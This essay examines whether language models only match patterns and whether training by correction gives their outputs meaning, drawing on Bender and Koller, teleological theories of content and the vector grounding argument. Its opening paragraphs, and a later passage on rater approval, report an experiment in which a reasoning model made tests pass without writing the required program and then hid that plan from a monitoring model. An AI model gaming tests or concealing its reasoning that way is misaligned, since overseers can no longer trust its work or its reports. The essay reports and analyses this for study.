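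Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in a controlled experiment in 2025. They used rewards to train a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to make the tests pass without writing the required program. This plan often appeared openly in its written reasoning, so a second language model could detect many of the cases by reading it. The researchers then trained another version and reduced the reward when the second model detected cheating in its reasoning.

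A little of this training made the model cheat less. After more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. The penalty applied to what the second model could detect, and training reduced that. The result is also another reason to be cautious about reading a model's written steps as a record of how it reached its answer.

Reward hacking is a failure of reliability, but it is not evidence that a model only matches patterns, because finding a loophole in an unfamiliar test can take as much skill as solving the task. The flaw is in what the developers chose to measure, and a more capable learner may exploit it more thoroughly.

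The same problem affects measurements of ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated, and it does not consider the figures robust.

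For example, suppose a model attempts twenty tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves six properly, cheats on ten and fails four. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure, and 60% if the evaluators exclude those attempts. The same attempts therefore give a time horizon above eight hours under the first and third methods, and below eight hours under the second.

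## Whether correction gives outputs something to be right or wrong about

Some critics who call language models pattern matchers mean that the models handle the forms of words without their meanings. A model could generalise perfectly and still be a pattern matcher in this sense, so test scores alone can't show whether these critics are right. In a survey of the philosophical debate, Millière (2026) traces disputes over "shallow pattern matching" to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

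### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from form alone. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. What the speaker intends to communicate is usually about something outside language.

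In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers in their place. The argument runs as follows:

1. The octopus has access only to the signals. It has never seen the coconuts and trees they are about, and it doesn't know what the senders intend.
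2. Patterns among signals do not reveal what the signals stand for.
3. However well the octopus learns the patterns, it therefore never learns what "coconut" means.
4. A language model trained only on text is in the same position.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail at questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. The argument is then only that the replies mean something to the islanders and nothing in themselves, with no prediction about how well the octopus performs.

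The second step needs qualifying, because the Othello network received only the names of squares and still formed a representation of the board. Patterns among signals can therefore reveal the structure of what they describe. But shared structure is not enough for reference. Othello's rules and starting position stay the same if the board is flipped along a diagonal, so the network's activity fits the flipped board just as well as the real one. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that such matches are too easy to find for a match alone to determine what a representation is about.

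The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They argue that people in conversation intend to communicate something and keep track of what the other person knows and believes, while language models learn by predicting text, without a listener whose beliefs they have to consider. On this view, the models combine word forms according to how probable the combinations are, with no intention behind the result. Readers find the text coherent because they look for an intention behind any text and supply one if it is missing.

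The last premise is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot means what it writes. It doesn't show the impression is wrong, since readers would have the same impression of a text with a real intention behind it. The premise about training describes only pretraining. Later stages train a model on people's reactions to its outputs, and whether this gives the model anything like an intention is a further question.

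*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* explains why words might need a speaker's intention to have meaning. The same words can express different things on different occasions, as "she went to the bank" does, and the speaker's intention determines which interpretation is correct. On this view, if language models have no intentions, their outputs have no meaning. The argument assumes that nothing else could determine the correct interpretation, but a history of correction might.

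### Functions and mistakes

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't be mistaken about fire the way a representation can. A theory of meaning has to explain how representations can be mistaken. Suppose a state in an animal's brain usually occurs when a cow is nearby, and sometimes when a horse is nearby at dusk. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "cow, or horse at dusk" and would be right every time. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought causation was not enough to determine what a state represents.

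Teleological theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). These functions are modeled on biological ones. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it is what helped animals with hearts survive. A heart has therefore failed if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently.

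Ruth Millikan applied this idea to signals in the 1980s. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to a particular place, and past dances helped the hive when there was nectar there. On her theory, the dance therefore represents nectar at that place. If the nectar is gone, the dance is wrong, even if every bee performs and follows it perfectly.

Fred Dretske gave individual learning a similar role. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A brain state that carries information about the light comes to control the pressing. It gains this control because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating that the light is on.

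Nicholas Shea's 2018 version is the easiest to apply to neural networks. As *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, Shea lists three processes that can set a standard of success: natural selection, contributing to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour. Learning from feedback matters here because language models did not evolve, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* observes that theories based solely on evolutionary history have difficulty with them.

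If Shea is right, correcting errors does more than improve performance. The Hebb rule doesn't compare outputs with a target, so nothing in the rule makes an output a failure, although engineers or evolution may have selected the learner for its results. Under the delta rule, the weights have their final values because of how earlier outputs compared with the target.

The standard is only as good as the target, however, and the targets in pretraining include whatever falsehoods the text contains.

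### The vector grounding argument

In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared early AI programs to somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for the vectors, or lists of numbers, inside a language model. They argue that linking words to pictures or to other words doesn't solve it, because pictures and words are themselves representations. In their view, referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, is what matters. They don't claim that language models understand anything or have minds.

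The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for this kind of grounding:

- The system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world.
- A history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying this information.

The case for the first condition is that people wrote the training text about a world they interact with, so facts about the world affect the text, and the text affects the model's weights. This link is indirect, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

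The second condition is harder to meet, and the argument relies mainly on fine-tuning with human feedback. The people who rank a model's answers for reward training usually judge them partly on truthfulness. Suppose a model sometimes answers "Sydney" and sometimes "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Raters prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, so training strengthens whatever internal states helped to produce that answer. The fact that Canberra is the capital therefore helps explain why the model has those states. If they later contribute to a false answer about the capital, they have failed to perform their function.

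A model that often hallucinates can still have states that refer to the world. The same reasoning applies to prey animals, which often flee from harmless noises because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. Coelho Mollo and Millière still count the alarm as representing predators.

They also deny that cameras or robot bodies are necessary or sufficient for reference. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link words to sights and movements in great detail, but its training would still compare predictions with recordings. SayCan, an early robot system, used a language model to break instructions into steps. Its engineers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body similarly gave the model no new standard.

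In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting cases. Training these models connects perception and action with success, so it can favour internal states that help the robot change the world as intended.

### Approval, text and truth

Human rankings record what raters approve of, which is not necessarily what is true. Suppose raters approve of every true answer and of false answers that sound plausible. Training would then favour a state that tracks what raters find plausible over one that tracks the truth, because the first would be rewarded every time and the second would miss some rewards. A convincing falsehood would then fulfil its function. Something similar happened in Baker's experiment at OpenAI, where penalising the cheating that a second model could detect did not remove the cheating it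 failed to detect.

A defender can answer that the function depends on why the raters approved. If they looked up the capital of Australia, the truth explains their approval. This answer works for facts that raters check, but not for those they can't. Even if the objection succeeds, the model's states would still be about something outside the text, the raters' reactions. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the related possibility that a model's states track features that matter for prediction or reward without matching any human concept.

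The argument is weaker for models that have only had pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that next-token prediction sets a standard within language, but suggest that it can sometimes produce a further function. The Othello network's board representation may have developed because tracking the discs helped it predict legal moves. But Vafa found that networks often reconstructed a wrong board with the same legal next moves, which limits how much this example can establish. In ordinary text, learning a widely repeated myth can lower the loss just as much as learning a well-documented fact.

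Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard, for example by giving a few colour names with their numerical codes and asking for the code of another colour. This suggestion is more speculative. The examples affect what the model computes, but if it gives the wrong code, nothing corrects it unless a user does.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that teleological theories explain what a state represents only by assuming that the system already uses its states in an organised way. Interventions can at least show that a trained network has such an organisation, since editing the Othello network's internal board changed the moves it predicted. How training produces that organisation is still unexplained.

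The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they guide behaviour successfully. A lookup table is an even clearer case. If a fact-checker corrects each entry until it is true, the entries are there because of how the world is, yet the table can't answer new questions. Block's conversation machine also has a history of selection, because its programmers kept only the sensible conversations. A teleologist can accept that such systems have simple representations, but then a system can have a standard of correctness and still only look up answers.

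### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home, greets his friends and writes philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson concluded that the copy recognises nobody, because it has never met anyone, and that its words have no meaning, because it never learned them.

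The same thing could in principle happen to a neural network if, by an extraordinary coincidence, its random starting weights equaled those of a finished chatbot. This network would contain the same algorithms as the trained one and give every answer with the same probability, although no error had ever changed it. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, its states would refer to nothing, and "Canberra" would be a correct answer only as a reader interpreted it. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because copying passes on the results of selection, much as offspring inherit hearts.

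Many philosophers find it hard to believe that meaning could depend on a difference that no test of the system can detect. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but on his theory learning from feedback could supply it later. This has an odd consequence if engineers give the chance network reward training with GRPO and all its answers are right. The scores are then all zero, as they are when every answer is wrong, and the weights do not change. The network has received feedback, but the feedback has reinforced nothing, so it is unclear whether its states have gained a function.

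Defenders can reply that content is supposed to explain success. The trained network answers "Canberra" because training favoured states that carry information about Australia, while the chance network does so by luck. These explanations do differ, but the difference gives the trained network no advantage on any future question. Corrections affect a network's behaviour only through its weights, so if history also fixes what the outputs mean, their meaning depends on a fact about the training process that nobody could learn by examining the trained network.

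### Meaning without a history

People who reject historical theories can define a function by what a part currently contributes to a system, or by the task people use the system for. On either definition, a trained network and an identical one that arose by chance would represent the same things. Error correction would matter as the practical way to build such a network, but it wouldn't be what makes the network's states meaningful. Evidence about what those states represent would have to come from interventions on the finished network instead of records of its training.

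If meaning requires a speaker's intentions, correction matters only if it produces intentions, and a low loss or a high reward doesn't show that it has. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, instead requires grounding, an organism's encounter with a world that matters to it. On this account, even very basic minds achieve grounding without representations. Language coordinates with that encounter but can't create it, so correcting a model's text would not provide grounding.

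Wolfgang Stegemann, another reader of the blog post, compared language models to a thermometer, which correlates with the temperature without understanding it. The comparison partly objects to a claim that Coelho Mollo and Millière don't make, since they do not say that language models understand anything. But Stegemann also denies that causes and functions can explain meaning at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière follow the mainstream theories in assuming the opposite, so their argument offers little to a reader who rejects that assumption.

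Even if a model's outputs have no meaning of their own, people can judge them true or false. A printed timetable has no intentions, but it is wrong if it lists a train at 9:10 that leaves at 9:40, because passengers read it by shared conventions. A chatbot's answer about somebody's birthday can be wrong in the same way. Researchers who measure hallucination rates need only this ordinary reading, so their results do not depend on any theory of what the network's internal states represent.
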